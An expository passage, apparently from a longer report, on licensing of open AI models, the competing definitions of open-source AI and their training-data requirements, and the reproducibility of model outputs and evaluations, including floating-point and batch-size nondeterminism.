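Fontana then found an awkward example in Nvidia's Nemotron-Parse 2.0. The release includes a Python script of several hundred lines that converts tables from LaTeX, a typesetting language, into HTML. The script has nothing to do with AI, but Nvidia's licence file covers all the source code in the folder. Someone who sues over the model would therefore also lose the right to use the script. If the script itself turned out to infringe, its true author would lose the right to use the model by suing.

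Dolan had argued earlier that ending only the rights to the weights would let people sue over the weights while keeping their rights to the tokeniser and configuration. That is a good reason to end the rights to a tokeniser too, since it has little use without the model, but not the rights to a general-purpose script. Fontana thinks the result may conflict with the Open Source Definition, which forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed work. Dolan considers everything in the release to be the licensed work.

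Doubts about copyright in weights make Fontana's example more important. If copyright does not protect weights, someone who has lost their OpenMDW rights may still be able to run the model, because the agreement contains no promise to stop. Copyright does protect the Python script, so the clause might then have its greatest effect on the parts of a release that have least to do with the dispute.

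Fleming (2026) argued that anyone with a copy of ordinary source code can inspect it to see whether an infringement claim is sound, but cannot check a claim about a model this way. This objection to the clause is fair for open-weight releases. It is much weaker for a fully open model such as Olmo 3, because a programmer can search the training data for their own code before deciding to sue.

The clause also protects people other than large technology companies. Dolan describes a publisher that decided not to release a model because it could not afford a lawsuit from a well-funded opponent. He also says that many custom licences have broader clauses. Chestek answered that courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, and that a licence should not treat copyright claims over training as unreasonable. Their disagreement is partly about who most needs protection. MIT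 and Apache 2.0 are clearly safer for a reuser who might one day have a copyright claim, as Dolan accepts.

### "Solely responsible"

Chestek also objected to the paragraph on clearing rights. The agreement grants permission "subject to your compliance", so if the paragraph creates a duty, a licensee who fails to clear the rights in the training data is in breach. Chestek imagined a developer who is sued over something a licensee did with the model. To limit its own liability, the developer tells the licensee that their licence has ended because they never cleared the rights. The licensee loses their business, even though clearing the rights was impossible.

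Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk. It contains no "you shall", and its three items are joined by "or", which would be an odd way to list duties. Apache 2.0 similarly makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate. Chestek cited a drafting manual that treats "is responsible for" as ambiguous because it can either create a duty or acknowledge an existing one.

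Shuji Sado (2026) found Dolan's reading more natural but did not think Chestek's was unreasonable, because another approved licence uses very similar words as an express condition. He proposed adding a sentence stating that the agreement does not independently require anyone to clear third-party rights. Dolan offered to put the explanation in the foundation's FAQ, since new licence text would not apply to models already released.

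The extra sentence seems the better solution for future releases. The foundation wrote the licence, but a dispute would be with Nvidia or whoever else released the model, and the foundation's explanation does not bind them. A court might still find it persuasive. Chestek was open to approving version 1.0, which lacks the copyright trigger, if the foundation fixed this paragraph.

### The review

The two sides also disagreed about how the Open Source Initiative should decide. Dolan relied on the text of the Open Source Definition, which has no rule about termination clauses, and on licences that the Initiative had already approved. Fontana pointed out that past approvals do not bind the Initiative. He also quoted its review rules, which require a licence to provide "software freedom" as well as meet the definition. The Initiative adopted that language in about 2019 because, as he recalls,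 skilled drafters argued that it had to approve any licence that broke no specific rule.

The Open Source Initiative had encouraged the foundation to submit OpenMDW, according to the Initiative's September newsletter, *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026). In it, the Initiative's executive director, Duane O'Brien, wrote that deciding whether software licences and procedures suit AI models would be "messy". The newsletter announced no decision. Developers can use the licence without approval, and many already do.

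### From base model to application

A base model's licence can apply to later users directly or through contracts with distributors. Under MIT and Apache 2.0, everyone who receives a copy gets permission directly from the original developer. Later distributors can add terms for their own contributions but cannot remove the original terms. OpenRAIL-M also requires each distributor to impose the banned uses on the next person by contract. This requirement matters if weights have no copyright, because the bans then bind only people who have accepted them by contract.

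If someone fine-tunes the earlier one-weight model from 2.036 to 2.046, they may choose terms for the change of 0.01, but a user of the new model needs permission for both the original weight and the change, because the two cannot be used separately. The fine-tuner can instead publish only the 0.01, which people then add to their own copy of the base model. Developers call a file of such changes an adapter. It can have its own licence, while the base model keeps its original terms.

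A quantised copy rounds a weight of 2.046 to 2.0. The person who made the copy has probably added nothing that copyright could protect, so they have no new rights to license. The base model's weight of 2.036 also rounds to 2.0, so nobody could tell from that one number which model the copy came from. With billions of weights, the resemblance would usually be easy to find.

Merging models requires permission from the owners of all the parent models. If one parent is under Apache 2.0 and the other bars commercial use, a company cannot safely sell the merged model.

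Some licence terms apply only when an application distributes the model. A phone app that contains the weights distributes it, so the app must include any notices the licence requires. A website that runs the model on its own servers sends users only the outputs, so MIT and Apache 2.0 require nothing of it. Meta's label requirement and K3's revenue clause, however, both apply to services.

Licence labels on derived models can be confusing. For example, DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1 and built one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on Llama 3.3. Hugging Face lists this model as MIT, but according to its model card, the base model was originally under Meta's licence. A company that filters models by the MIT label would find it and might miss that note. The model's name also begins with "DeepSeek", although Meta's licence requires "Llama" to come first.

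### How often licences change or disappear

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). As people fine-tuned models and then fine-tuned the results, the licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, which often violated the original terms.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) tracks licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face to 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application had a permissive licence.

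That figure probably overstates the number of breaches. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on a GitHub project is usually licensing their own code. If the program downloads Llama from Hugging Face when it runs, the programmer has neither relicensed nor distributed Llama. But a user who sees only the MIT licence may not realise that the model has other terms, so the figure is still a good measure of how often people could be misled.

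Permissive licence terms are often missing too. In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the licence text, almost the same share as for datasets. Even when a model included the correct notices, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept them.

Many models have no licence at all, as the count cited by White and colleagues showed. If copyright protects such a model, a reuser has no clear permission to use it, but if nothing protects it, the reuser doesn't need permission. A cautious company would avoid an unlicensed model or ask its developer for a licence.

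### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory releases a base model under OpenRAIL-M. A fine-tuner accepts the licence, trains the model on medical textbooks and uploads the result labelled "MIT", without the original licence or its list of banned uses. A volunteer quantises that version and uploads it with no licence. A company then runs the quantised copy on its servers and sells medical advice, which OpenRAIL-M forbids. Neither the volunteer nor the company has seen the laboratory's terms.

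| Party | If copyright protects the weights | If the licence is only a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Not in breach | Not in breach |
| Fine-tuner | Infringes copyright and breaks the contract | Breaks the contract |
| Volunteer | Infringes copyright, though in good faith | Not in breach, having no contract with the laboratory |
| Company | Infringes copyright, though in good faith | Not in breach, for the same reason |

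The fine-tuner is in breach either way. In the copyright column, the MIT label does not protect the volunteer or the company, because the fine-tuner cannot give away rights that belong to the laboratory. People who copy innocently are still liable under US copyright law, although a court can reduce the damages. The company would also be unlikely to recover its losses from the fine-tuner, because the MIT License disclaims all warranties.

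If the licence is only a contract, a ban on giving medical advice stops binding later users once someone passes the model on without it. The laboratory can sue the fine-tuner who left the ban out, but it has no licence claim against the company giving the advice.

The company could have protected itself by tracing the model back to its base model and reading the base model's licence, which takes a few minutes if each model card lists its parent model. If the laboratory had used Apache 2.0, selling medical advice would not have broken the licence. The fine-tuner and the volunteer would only have needed to restore the licence text and notices and mark the files they had changed.

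## What the definitions of open-source AI require

A licence sets out what people may do with the parts of a model they receive, but it doesn't oblige the developer to release any particular part. A developer can release a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and publish nothing else. The published definitions of open-source AI specify which parts a release must contain to qualify, and they differ mainly on training data.

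### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative started work on its definition in 2022 and originally planned to finish in 2025. According to the Initiative, partners feared that by then "open-source AI" would have lost any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would have defined it without the open-source community. (The EU's AI Act does have its own criteria.) The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted the definition to come with examples of existing AI systems that met it, which limited how much the drafters could require.

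The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) starts from the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative says this form consists of data information, code and parameters.

Data information is the description of the training data and the lists of public and third-party sources. It must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must be released under terms the Initiative approves, so that others can copy it and build on it, but the definition does not require the data to be released under such terms.

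The code requirement covers the complete source code for training and running the system. It must fully specify how the developer processed and filtered the data and trained the system. The examples in the text include training settings, tokenisers, validation and testing code, and any code used for hyperparameter search. All of the code needs an OSI-approved licence.

The parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings, need only be released under "OSI-approved terms". The Initiative chose "terms" over "licence" because nobody yet knows whether weights have an owner who could license them. It still wants the release to include a statement that the weights are free to use. Intermediate checkpoints and the final optimiser state are listed only as things a release "might include". A developer can therefore satisfy the definition without releasing either, in which case outsiders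 cannot resume the training run where it stopped.

Under the OSAID, a developer who withholds the training code cannot call the weights alone open source, because "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to derive them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models therefore do not qualify, even though their licence, Apache 2.0, is OSI-approved. A developer who publishes every component under OpenMDW does not yet meet the definition either, because the OSI had not announced by September 2026 whether it would approve that licence.

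### How the Initiative tested its drafts

In early 2024 four groups of volunteers examined Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a computer-vision library. They voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Based on the votes, the Open Source Initiative rated training code, inference code, architecture, weights and supporting libraries as "required", data-processing code as "likely required" and training datasets as "maybe required".

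The Initiative admits that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require datasets would let in models such as Llama that were clearly not open source. Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems whose developers described them as open, doing most of the reviews in May 2024.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
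| Would probably pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These passes and failures are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the volunteers never finished their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. Arctic, OpenCV and Viking were among the 13 systems but have no published result, and LLM360 assessed its own models.

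The reviewers also worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, not the final text. Version 0.0.8 listed details about data sources, selection and labelling as examples of what a developer might disclose, but the final version requires them. A model that passed in May 2024 might therefore need better documentation to pass now. The Initiative calls the results part of a learning process and says that in future it will review only legal documents and leave individual AI systems to others.

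The test also provides little evidence about whether a description of the training data can replace the data itself, because the developers of all five models that passed had published their data or the means to rebuild it. The Initiative was checking whether its draft would keep Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. The draft did both, which is a reason to think it matched the drafters' sense of which models were open.

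### The Model Openness Framework

Under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), a system is either open source or not. The Model Openness Framework (MOF), by White and colleagues, grades a release by how complete it is. It divides 17 components among three classes, and each class includes everything in the classes below it.

| Class | Components it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card; sample outputs are optional |
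| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints; metadata is optional |

White and colleagues count a component towards completeness only if its licence is open. A developer can leave out a dataset with a restrictive licence and accept a lower class, but a release whose weights have a restrictive licence gets no class. BLOOM gets no class because its OpenRAIL licence bans certain uses. White and colleagues call it "source-available", an older term for software whose code people can read but not freely reuse.

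The Model Openness Framework makes one large exception for training datasets, which can count towards Class I, the top class, under any licence or none. A developer who trains on web pages that belong to thousands of other people can therefore reach Class I by publishing the pages. This makes Class I useful to scientists, who mainly need to see the data, but it does not guarantee open data. A company that wants to redistribute the dataset still has to work out who owns it.

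The bottom class is harder to reach than its name suggests because it requires a data card and, where one exists, the final optimiser state. Most open-weight releases omit the optimiser state, so on a literal reading many permissively licensed models do not qualify for any class.

The Open Source Initiative's checklist maps the OSAID onto these components. The OSAID's requirements don't follow the order of the classes, although the checklist suggests imagining the definition as a bar across them. The checklist requires data-processing code, which belongs to Class I, but makes the model card and evaluation results optional, although Class III requires both. A release could therefore satisfy the OSAID but miss Class III because it lacks a model card, or reach Class II but fail the OSAID because its developer kept the filtering scripts private.

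The checklist is harder to apply to data. If a developer publishes the datasets, the data requirement "should be satisfied". Otherwise, reviewers must "extrapolate" from the research paper, the technical report and the data card, and decide for themselves whether these contain enough information. The Initiative calls this an area for further research and warns against using the checklist as an operating manual.

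### Proposals that require the data

According to OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, Bruce Perens thinks the Open Source Definition, which he wrote, can cover AI without a new definition because the software and the training data both count as source code. The existing rule about supplying source code would then apply to the data too. Since the Open Source Definition also requires a licence that allows modification and redistribution, developers would have to publish the data and give people permission to change it and pass it on.

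This has the advantage of simplicity, but OpenWeight points out that some models go on learning while people use them. Their training data keeps changing, so the developer has no fixed set of files to hand over.

Debian's developers considered a similar rule. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal by Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, that eight others seconded. Under this proposal, AI models released with a suitable licence but "without original training data or program" would not comply with the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the Open Source Definition is based. Debian could not include them in "main", the section of its archive that makes up the official operating system. The proposal left open whether they could go in the separate "non-free" section.

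Discussion opened on 21 April 2025. Zhou amended the proposal and later withdrew it, and Debian's page on it records no reason. He had called for a project-wide decision so that the people who run the archive would not have to judge models one at a time. Without a resolution, they presumably still do.

According to an appendix to the proposal, a model of this kind may comply with the OSAID and still fail Debian's test. A model whose weights, training data and training code all have free licences would pass. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, noted that many cases fall between these two. The proposal rules out models trained on data that is private, proprietary or inaccessible to the public. It is less clear about data that anyone can download but nobody has licensed, such as the large collections of web pages on which most fully documented language models were trained.

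The Free Software Foundation is stricter on this point. According to a presentation of its views at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels, in 2025, training data should be free and users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. Unlike Perens, the Foundation does not call the data source code. According to the slides, the non-software parts of a machine-learning application have no equivalent of source code, but users still need them to study and modify the application.

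In a statement that FOSS Force (2025) quotes, the Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical records, but it would still call the whole application nonfree. The Foundation says using the application could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job that society needs, such as diagnosing disease. Even then, its software would have to be free, and users would need a practical way to train it further, retrain it from scratch, or both.

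The Free Software Foundation repeated its main demands in April 2026 while condemning the Responsible AI Licences, which include OpenRAIL. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its list of what users need: complete training inputs, configuration settings, the trained model and the source code. These principles are not yet a finished definition, and the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page describes the Foundation's work on machine learning as continuing. For now the Directory judges only the software in machine learning applications, so an entry there is not evidence that a model's data is free.

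### A separate name for open weights

The Open Weight Definition, still at draft 0.1, is based on the assumption that many developers will never release their training data. OpenWeight therefore wants developers to call a model "Open Weight" instead of "Open Source" whenever its training data is unavailable or lacks a suitable licence.

One definition of open weights copies the Open Source Definition as closely as possible and applies it to weights. Belshaw, in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, lists free redistribution as its first requirement. It presumably also keeps the ban on discriminating against persons or fields of use, since it changes so little of the original. If so, it excludes Llama 4 and Kimi K3, which nearly everybody calls open-weight. The definition is therefore fairly strict about the licence, though it requires developers to release little.

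The backers of the Open Weight Definition agree with Perens that data is the true source of a model. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the OSAID, allows some models with private data to be called open source, but OpenWeight's backers would rather give such models a different name to protect the term "open source". Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* quotes one backer, Johnston, as saying that buyers could then tell open-source models from "those that are merely available for use".

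### The case for requiring the data

In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, written in October 2024, shortly before the OSAID appeared, Zhou argues that if a developer hides the training data, nobody else can diagnose why a model has begun to insert advertisements into its answers and produce a clean version. In ordinary open-source software, a programmer could find the code that opens an advertising window, delete it and recompile.

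Zhou overstates this slightly. Fine-tuning would probably suppress most of the advertisements, although it could not remove their cause. If the release satisfied the OSAID, others could also use the training code and the lists of public data to retrain the model without the suspect sites. His example is strongest when the advertisements came from data that only the developer holds.

Zhou also argues that keeping data private limits competition. Collecting and cleaning data is expensive, so a developer who keeps the result private also keeps an advantage, which Zhou calls a barrier that protects monopoly. A community can grow around such a model and build on it, but only the original developer can improve the model's foundations. A participant in the Initiative's forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* adds that for many models most of the work seems to go into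 the dataset. Outsiders cannot contribute to work they can't see, which conflicts with the open-source movement's promotion of collaboration.

OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) describes dependence on open-weight models as "a tenancy". It argues that free software lasted because its developers needed only a laptop and some time, and because the GPL prevented anyone from making the code proprietary again. Weights have no equivalent of the GPL, it argues, and a company that keeps its data and training code private can withdraw access. Such a company can decline to release its next model, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. The argument also fits Olmo badly, though the essay counts it among the capable open-weight models. The data, methods and training code behind Olmo 3 are all public, so another group with enough money could continue the work.

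One of the best examples for the critics comes from the Open Source Initiative itself. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and then forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, and the Initiative says the study was possible only because Olmo is open source. But the OSAID requires neither the full dataset nor the checkpoints, so a model could earn the same label with a description of its training data and a single set of weights, and nobody could repeat the experiment on it.

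### The case for accepting a description

The Initiative mainly argues that people who change a trained model often start from its weights, as Moonshot did when it built K3.1 Pro from K3. If the preferred form is whatever developers use, the original data often isn't part of it. For larger changes that require retraining, the Initiative thinks that code and data information are enough to start a fork (an independent version). Its developers could remove the private data and train on open data alone.

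The Initiative's legal argument is stronger. Some laws allow training on a text but not republishing it. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* argues that a duty to publish the data would therefore limit open-source developers to texts they may redistribute, while companies with closed models could train on everything the law allows. The Initiative wants the two to compete on equal terms.

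The same participant rejects the comparison between weights and a compiled program, arguing that a model's files fully define its calculations, whether or not anyone knows the training data. The claim about the files is correct, but it doesn't help much with the freedom to study, because knowing every multiplication in a model with a trillion weights does not explain why it gives a particular answer.

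Aigars Mahinovs (2025) argued on Debian's mailing list that reproducing a model requires access to its data but not the right to redistribute it. He was replying to another Debian developer, Wouter Verhelst, who had argued that nobody can build a model legally, openly and reproducibly without that right. In Mahinovs's view, a developer need only record which data they gathered, where it came from, and its hash, a kind of checksum, so that someone else can fetch the same files and check that they match.

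This works well for a large public file that many people keep, such as a Wikipedia dump. It works less well for millions of separate web pages, many of which will change or vanish, and it doesn't work at all for hospital records. Mahinovs also objected that Debian's guidelines have never made reproducibility a condition of freedom, and that adding that condition would be a different and much larger change.

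The Initiative similarly compares training to reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the source into exactly the same binary. It says that the Open Source Definition makes such builds possible without requiring them, and that the OSAID does the same for training. The comparison fails for private data. A programmer with the complete source code needs only to use the tools carefully to make a reproducible build, but someone with only a description of medical records lacks the data needed to repeat the training.

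The Initiative's last argument is that open-source AI would occupy a tiny niche if it had to use only open data. This is exaggerated if open data means data that anyone can download and inspect, as some critics propose. Olmo 3 and the models that passed in 2024 meet that condition. The warning is accurate if the data itself must be free, as other critics, including Perens and the Free Software Foundation, want. Olmo 3 fails this stricter condition because it was trained on web pages whose writers never licensed them. The models that meet it include Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile and performs roughly as well as the models of 2023.

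It is also unclear how many more models qualify under the Initiative's looser rule. Soofi S is one example, since one of its data sources is commercially licensed. Requiring published data would exclude it, but that seems a small loss compared with the one the Initiative predicts. The looser rule is easier to defend in medicine, where the choice may be between describing a dataset and releasing nothing.

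The Open Source Initiative says that open source should give everyone the same ability to fork a system as its original developers. A model that a hospital trains on private records falls short of that standard, because only the hospital can retrain it on those records. This is true even if the hospital has good legal reasons for withholding them. The Free Software Foundation seems to give a clearer answer here, because it allows people to use the model but still tells them that something is missing.

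The two sides are closer on data that developers can legally share. The Initiative's FAQ lists "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. Adding this to the definition itself would address part of the critics' complaint without excluding any medical models.

### Whether a description is enough to rebuild a model

The OSAID's main test is whether a skilled person could use the data information to build a "substantially equivalent system". The Initiative explains that a "skilled person" is someone with the knowledge, experience and competence for the job, but it does not explain how close the new system must be to the original or what to compare.

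An earlier draft, version 0.0.8, required that a skilled person be able to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final text dropped those words, so it no longer specifies whether building a similar model from different data meets the requirement.

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the inputs used to compare them. In the one-weight model, the developer's weight was 2.036, and a reuser who followed the written description and took fresh measurements got 1.986. For x = 4, the two versions predict 8.14 and 7.94. The difference of 0.2 is no larger than the measurement error, so they are equivalent for any practical purpose at that input. For x = 100, they predict 203.6 and 198.6, and the difference of 5 could matter a great deal.

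For large models also, a similar average score is poor evidence of a similar model. Llama 7B and the Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens have the same number of weights and had the same amount of training, but on different collections of text. Their averages over eleven tests differ by just over a point, close enough for many people to call them equivalent, yet they differ by 13.6 points on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense. Comma's developers did not build it as a copy of Llama, so this gap is not a failed reconstruction.

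A description as vague as "filtered web pages, code and academic papers" would clearly be inadequate, because it fits Olmo 3 and dozens of other models. The OSAID also requires the filtering code. Someone with Olmo's scripts and the same Common Crawl snapshots could repeat the filtering without guessing any thresholds. For a model trained entirely on public data, the requirement is realistic, provided that the sources stay online and the skilled person has the money. They would not get identical weights. The Initiative says that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run reliably.

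When training data is private, outsiders can't determine whether its description is detailed enough to build a "substantially equivalent" system. A second hospital might follow the description, train on its own patients' records and get a model that misses a disease the first hospital's model catches. The description might have been incomplete, or the patients might have been different. Researchers could find out by training on both sets of records, but without the originals they largely have to trust the person who wrote the description. The OSAID doesn't require that person, or anyone else, to test whether the description is sufficient.

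### Current models under each definition

The table applies each set of rules to what the developers have released. No organisation has certified these results. For the MOF, the table gives the highest class each release could reach, assuming the smaller documents are in order.

| Model | OSAID | MOF | Debian's 2025 proposal | Perens and the Free Software Foundation | Open Weight Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
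| Comma v0.1 | Yes | Class I | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Class I | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Apertus | Yes | Class I | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Soofi S | Yes, say its developers | Class II | No | No | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 | Uncertain | Class II or none | No | No | Depends on the licence |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | Class III | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Class III | No | No | Yes |
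| Kimi K3 | No | None | No | No | Probably not |

Olmo 3 and Apertus are about as transparent as large language models get, but the strictest definitions still exclude them because their developers could publish the web pages in the training data but had no power to license them. The developers would have to train on different text to meet these definitions, since being more open would not solve the licensing problem.

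Nemotron 3 is the hardest to classify. Nvidia has released much of its data but not all, so whether it meets the OSAID depends on how well Nvidia describes the rest, and on the licence, since Nvidia has used several. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are easier to classify. Their licences are as permissive as any in the table, but neither developer released the training data or the complete training code. Even placing them in Class III is lenient, because their weights come without the optimiser state.

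Kimi K3 fails the Open Weight Definition and gets no MOF class because its licence has a revenue clause. K3.1 Pro has the same gaps in data and training code, so even with a permissive licence it would be only as open as gpt-oss-120b. Prelude 9B could rise from MOF Class II to Class I if OpenEuroLLM publishes the data from the last training phase as planned.

A single row also doesn't show differences within a release. The European Open Source AI Index, last updated in August 2026, scores the base model's data and weights separately from those of the version people use. Its entries include Apertus-70B and Olmo 3. A developer might document the web text behind a base model thoroughly but say almost nothing about the conversations used to train it as an assistant. The OSAID covers all training data, so such a release should fail, but a reviewer who checked only the base model's data could easily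 pass it.

Mozilla's 2026 review found that none of the sixteen releases it examined included the data recipe that the OSAID requires. This suggests that the best-known releases usually fail to meet the definition, although Olmo 3's developers did publish their data recipe.

According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*, the same report finds that "open source models" account for a third of all tokens. One of its sources is OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, so the total probably leaves out some models. The Initiative named Mozilla among its partners in putting the OSAID into practice. If Mozilla's report calls models open source when they lack the data recipe, the definition has had little effect on how people use the term.

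### Plans for revision

The Initiative always presented version 1.0 as a first step. In October 2024, just before publishing it, the Initiative brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris for two days to discuss training data, which it describes as the most contentious part of the process. Their recommendations went into a separate white paper and did not change the definition. For 2025, the Initiative planned mainly to promote the definition at conferences and to refine its practical use with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Carnegie Mellon University.

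The Open Source Initiative began a new round of discussion in 2026. It invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to its *Open Source AI Salon* in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October to examine the impact of its Open Source AI Definition and how different sectors apply it. Guests could suggest other experts but were asked not to share the invitation. In 2024, by contrast, everyone who volunteered to help draft the definition was given a role.

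The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published on 10 November, describes the Raleigh meeting as the first in a series about the definition's future. Version 1.0 of the definition remained current, and developers who want to call a model open source still have to meet its requirements on data information, code and parameters.

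## What can be reproduced at each level of openness

The OSAID requires enough information to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but reproducing a model can mean several things, each of which requires different parts of a release. Some people want the released weights to give the same answer twice, and others want to repeat the developer's test scores. A team with more money may want to train a new model that performs about as well, or even one whose weights match the original exactly.

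| Aim | What it needs | Least open release that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Same output from the same weights | Weights, tokeniser, chat template, inference code, exact prompt and settings; matching software, chips and batch size | Open weights |
| Repeating a published evaluation | All of the above, plus the test questions, scoring code and number of runs | Open weights with evaluation code |
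| Retraining to similar performance | Training code, hyperparameters, computing power, and the data or a good substitute | Training code with a detailed data description |
| Retraining to identical weights | The exact data in its exact order, starting weights, random seeds, every change made during the run; matching software and chips | Fully open, with complete logs |

All of this is easy with the one-weight model, because anyone who has the three measurements and the least-squares formula gets 2.036 every time. With a large model, even the first aim can fail.

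### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, and the inference code then picks a token, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the code always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. *The Token Not Taken* points out that fixing the random seed controls only the randomness in picking a token. The scores can still change between runs.

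The results change because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. The first calculation therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 before subtracting.

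Most language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the result. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is lost to rounding.

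Every token score depends on sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics chip splits among many processors. This can make the scores differ slightly between runs. The differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In one of two runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverged from there.

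Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel tasks on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this common explanation is mostly wrong. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. It attributes the variation instead to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

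### How much outputs vary, and two remedies

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

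The company then rewrote the inference code so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard code and 42 seconds with the best version of the new code. That slowdown is acceptable for research, but a company serving millions of users would need about 60% more chips to handle the same number of requests at the same speed.

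Yuan and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to calculate in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three of the 30 questions. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both variations disappeared on this test. Their software, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32.

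Thinking Machines Lab's code guarantees the same answer on one machine, but a different type of chip or software version may still give a different one. Higher precision reduces differences across machines by making rounding errors smaller, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, the DeepSeek model's accuracy still varied by 0.12 points on a larger set of 500 mathematics problems.

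Changing the batch size doesn't always change a model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt with Qwen3-8B, in which the answer changed at token 58 in a batch of eight but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. One prompt is too few to show how often such changes happen.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) investigates a newer idea, fine-tuning the model to widen the margin between the top tokens so that rounding is less likely to reverse their order. This might make a future model's outputs more consistent, but it cannot help anyone reproduce the outputs of an existing model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

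### Repeating a published evaluation

An evaluation often doesn't need an exact match, since a researcher mainly wants to know whether the score is reliable. Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model several times with some randomness and reporting the average with error bars. A single greedy run looks more precise than it is. For example, a three-point gain on AIME from one run amounts to one question, and a different batch size might remove it.

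Differences in test software can affect scores much more than rounding. In the results that Ettinger and colleagues published with Olmo 3, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scores 0.0% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It scores 22.3% on a version of the same test translated into other programming languages, so it can presumably solve some of the problems in Python too. The most likely explanation is that the test software did not handle the format of Granite's answers. Ettinger and colleagues released their evaluation code, so anyone can look for the cause.

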